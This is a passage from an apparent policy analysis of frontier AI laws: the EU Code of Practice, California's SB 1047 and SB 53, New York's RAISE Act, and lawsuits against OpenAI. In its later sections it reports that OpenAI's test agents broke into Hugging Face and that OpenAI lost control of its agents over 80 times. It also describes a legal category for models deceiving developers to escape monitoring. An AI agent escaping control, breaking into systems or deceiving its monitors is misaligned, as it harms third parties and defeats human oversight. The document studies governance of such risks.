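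The promises had more influence on the Code of Practice. The act instructs the Commission's AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it encourages such codes, and by 2025 the Seoul commitments and the companies' own policies were among the most detailed approaches available. The code's framework, risk tiers and rule against proceeding all have counterparts in those commitments and policies.

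The code later influenced OpenAI's commitments in turn. It requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 has the same four categories and also sorts models into "risk tiers". The code almost certainly shaped these categories, since OpenAI wrote the document to show how its practices fit regulatory requirements. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework has no category for manipulation or loss of control, so the European drafters had widened the list of dangers that the company promised to assess.

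### Two governors and a ban on dangerous releases

Before they passed SB 53, California legislators approved a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, also by Wiener. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, to have an independent audit every year.

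SB 1047's ban resembled the promise companies made in Seoul to stop if no safeguard was enough, but there each company set its own limit. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued a developer and asked a court to decide whether a risk was unreasonable. Judges would have had a say in how much risk was acceptable, whether the company had assessed its model correctly, and whether it could release the model.

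OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the Seoul commitments in May and opposed SB 1047 that summer. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that a state law would slow innovation. Anthropic asked for changes. After legislators made many of them, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Musk supported the bill. The bill was an early opportunity for the leading developers to let someone outside the company judge their conduct, and most declined it, though a company can object to a state law for good reasons and still keep its own promise.

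Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His veto message did not cite the companies' promises as a reason to wait, so the evidence that they stopped the bill is weak, and the lobbying against it was much more visible.

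He signed SB 53 exactly a year later. It does not ban dangerous releases or require a shutdown or an audit. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis lists the company as a supporter alongside labor and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless amended.

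In August 2025, OpenAI had asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if the developer had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. A voluntary agreement would then have replaced a state duty, which is close to what critics of such agreements fear. The final act is much narrower. State officials may accept a federal standard in place of California's incident-reporting rules, but not in place of the duty to publish and follow a framework. After Newsom signed the act, OpenAI welcomed the prospect of harmonizing it with federal rules, and Meta called the act a positive step.

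Companies' attitudes changed between the two bills in a way that fits the idea that promises make a law easier to comply with. Developers with safety policies objected far less to being required to have a policy than to a limit they had not chosen. That helped SB 53 pass, but it also meant that the easiest law to pass was one that let developers choose the limit.

In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, only after legislative leaders had agreed to rewrite it. "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill", she wrote in her signing memorandum, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). On March 27, 2026, she signed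 the amendments, which removed the ban.

Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the weaker text to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. California's SB 53 gave Hochul an obvious replacement. Newsom had called it a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The companies' promises therefore reached New York mostly through California's law.

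Legislators had finished all of these laws by March 2026, so the widely reported attacks by AI agents that summer could not have influenced the wording. The attacks matter more for how officials use the laws.

The two state histories are stronger evidence for the critics than the 2023 White House ceremony, because legislators in both states voted for an outside limit on releases and a governor then removed it. But the governors made that choice, under pressure from open lobbying by companies. The voluntary policies contributed mainly by giving the governors something milder to sign.

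### Who makes the five decisions under each law

The laws divide the five decisions as follows.

| Decision | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much risk is acceptable | The legislature defines catastrophic risk; the developer sets the thresholds and decides what to accept | As in California | The developer sets its criteria; the Commission can conclude that it has not reduced systemic risk enough |
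| How developers test for it | The developer chooses its tests and publishes its approach | As in California | The act requires state-of-the-art evaluation, and the code adds detail; the Commission can carry out its own evaluation |
| Who judges the result | The developer; the attorney general can challenge false statements and breaches of the framework | The developer; the new office and the attorney general can act on certain breaches | The developer first; the Commission can reach its own conclusion |
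| Who can stop a model | The developer | The developer | The developer; the Commission can also require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market |
| Who can change the policy | The developer, which must review its policy every year and publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days | As in California | The developer, which must send changes to the AI Office and explain them |

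In California and New York, developers still decide most of what matters in a safety policy. Each legislature decided which companies the law covers, what harm counts as catastrophic and which subjects a policy must address, but left developers to set how likely a catastrophe may be before they have to stop. Two companies could set very different limits and both comply, as long as each published its own and kept to it.

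The Commission has more power. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to reduce a systemic risk. If that is not enough, it can have the model restricted or taken off the European market. The act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. Of the three laws, only this one gives a public body a clear route to stopping a model because it is too dangerous, rather than because the company broke its own rules.

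The penalties also differ. California's attorney general can ask a court for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could therefore fine a company with annual revenue of $20 billion up to $600 million. California's maximum for one violation would be 0.005% of that company's revenue.

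The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The code also calls for signatories to assess risks during development, but the Commission's strongest remedies, such as withdrawing a model from sale, apply only to products. California's act provides no such remedies, but it covers models that a developer uses only internally. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face involved experimental models during a test, so California's act fits that incident better in some ways, even though its penalties are weaker.

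The public also learns different things under each law. Californians can read a developer's framework on its website, although the company may black out trade secrets and information that would endanger security. Under the EU code, the company sends its framework to the AI Office and publishes a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. EU officials can therefore act on a document that few EU voters can read. Flinders and Wood would call this governmental depoliticization, because an expert office takes the decision away from a company but also moves it some distance from public argument.

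### Whether an enforceable policy is a public decision

Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that SB 53 leaves it "totally up to" the companies "to choose what the rules are" and requires only that they follow through. By his account, the state enforces rules that the companies choose for themselves.

Johnston's summary leaves out some of what the act changes. A developer can no longer decline to have a policy, as several Seoul signatories did. The policy must cover every required subject, and the developer must disclose material changes to it. The developer must also tell the state about the risks of its unreleased models, which was voluntary for every company in 2023. These duties make public debate better informed and give a legislature that wants to set its own limits a starting point.

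The legislature acknowledged the law's limits in its findings. It said that it intended to create more transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". It also said that further legislation may be needed to cover smaller developers.

Enforceable policies are a weaker check because companies do not have to keep promises they made before the law existed. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The act requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. Anthropic published both at once, so it would have complied even if that rule applied.

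It may not have applied, because in December 2025 Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its duties under SB 53, and said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy. OpenAI also has two documents, the Preparedness Framework and the newer Frontier Governance Framework. A developer can put its minimum commitments in the document the state enforces and its more ambitious promises in the one it regards as voluntary. Companies have a sensible reason to do this, because lawyers and regulators need precise duties, while a safety team may want to set goals it is unsure of meeting. But it means the best-known promises may not be enforceable.

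The attorney general has one way around this, because SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, wherever they make them. A company that falsely claimed to follow its voluntary policy could therefore break the law, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But the law would not stop a company from honestly announcing that it had lowered its standard.

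Under SB 53, California now enforces the limits that developers choose. Companies already set their own limits before the law, so "transfer" is still the wrong word for what happened. Elected legislators in California and New York each voted for a public limit, then accepted a law without one. Voters can hold them and their governors responsible for that, unlike in 2023, when the arrangement rested only on company promises. A later legislature can also replace the developer's threshold with its own by amending a single section.

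The law firm Wiley describes parts of New York's final act as a marked departure from California's. The state's office in the Department of Financial Services could add to developers' duties without a new statute if it uses its rulemaking power ambitiously. It could also reduce those duties, because it can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

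### Enforcement and lawsuits so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own policy required for a model with High cyber capability. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company argued that its policy was ambiguously worded and was meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods.

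That defense shows why it is hard to enforce a rule against the company that wrote it. A company has to guess how a court will read an ambiguous law, but it can say what it meant by its own rule and clarify the text afterward. Although a court would not have to accept OpenAI's reading, it would have little evidence of what the rule means except the company's own words.

In September the Midas Project made a more straightforward complaint. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to assess each new model on four categories of risk and assign it a tier from one to three in each. Forlini reports that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to the June preview of GPT-5.6, to GPT-5.6 or to GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counted at least three violations. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied and that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But that framework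 includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger that had been in the news all summer.

Even if the Midas Project is right on all three counts, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. The accusation showed that outsiders can use a published policy to find a possible breach, as Christiano hoped in 2023. But they could do so only because the policy contained specifics, which gives other developers a reason to write more vaguely.

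SB 53's rules on reporting incidents may not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The act counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents: theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, but nobody is known to have died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. It would have qualified only under the category for deceiving the developer, if at all. The EU code has a wider category of serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, which signatories must report within five days.

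California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the break-in in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that the state was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California laws. Fifteen states joined in demanding transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

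On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, broke its internal policies and kept testing dangerous models in an environment it knew was flawed. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports the reply from OpenAI's spokesman, who said that the state was singling out the company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident.

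Part of the complaint resembles a case under SB 53, but Bonta brought it under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs rely on violations of other statutes, so SB 53 can still play a part. Under SB 53, the state can collect a limited fine. The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks, and Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up profits from the practices he considers dangerous.

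Four nonprofits sued five developers in the same court a few days before Bonta did. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI. The nonprofits argue that the companies cannot reliably control their models, and they quote the companies' own warnings as evidence. They too relied on the Unfair Competition Law, since only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53 and a citizen who thinks a developer's threshold is too high has no claim under that act.

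Developers can also go to court. In December 2025 xAI sued over another California law, which requires companies to disclose information about their training data, calling it an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). SB 53 is less exposed to this argument because it lets developers withhold trade secrets, but any state that required much fuller disclosure could expect a similar suit.

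The case against OpenAI could do more than SB 53 has to change who decides. If Bonta wins the order he wants, a judge will use an 1872 nuisance law to set conditions on how a frontier developer tests its models, including unreleased ones. California's legislature has not given any official that power over AI companies.
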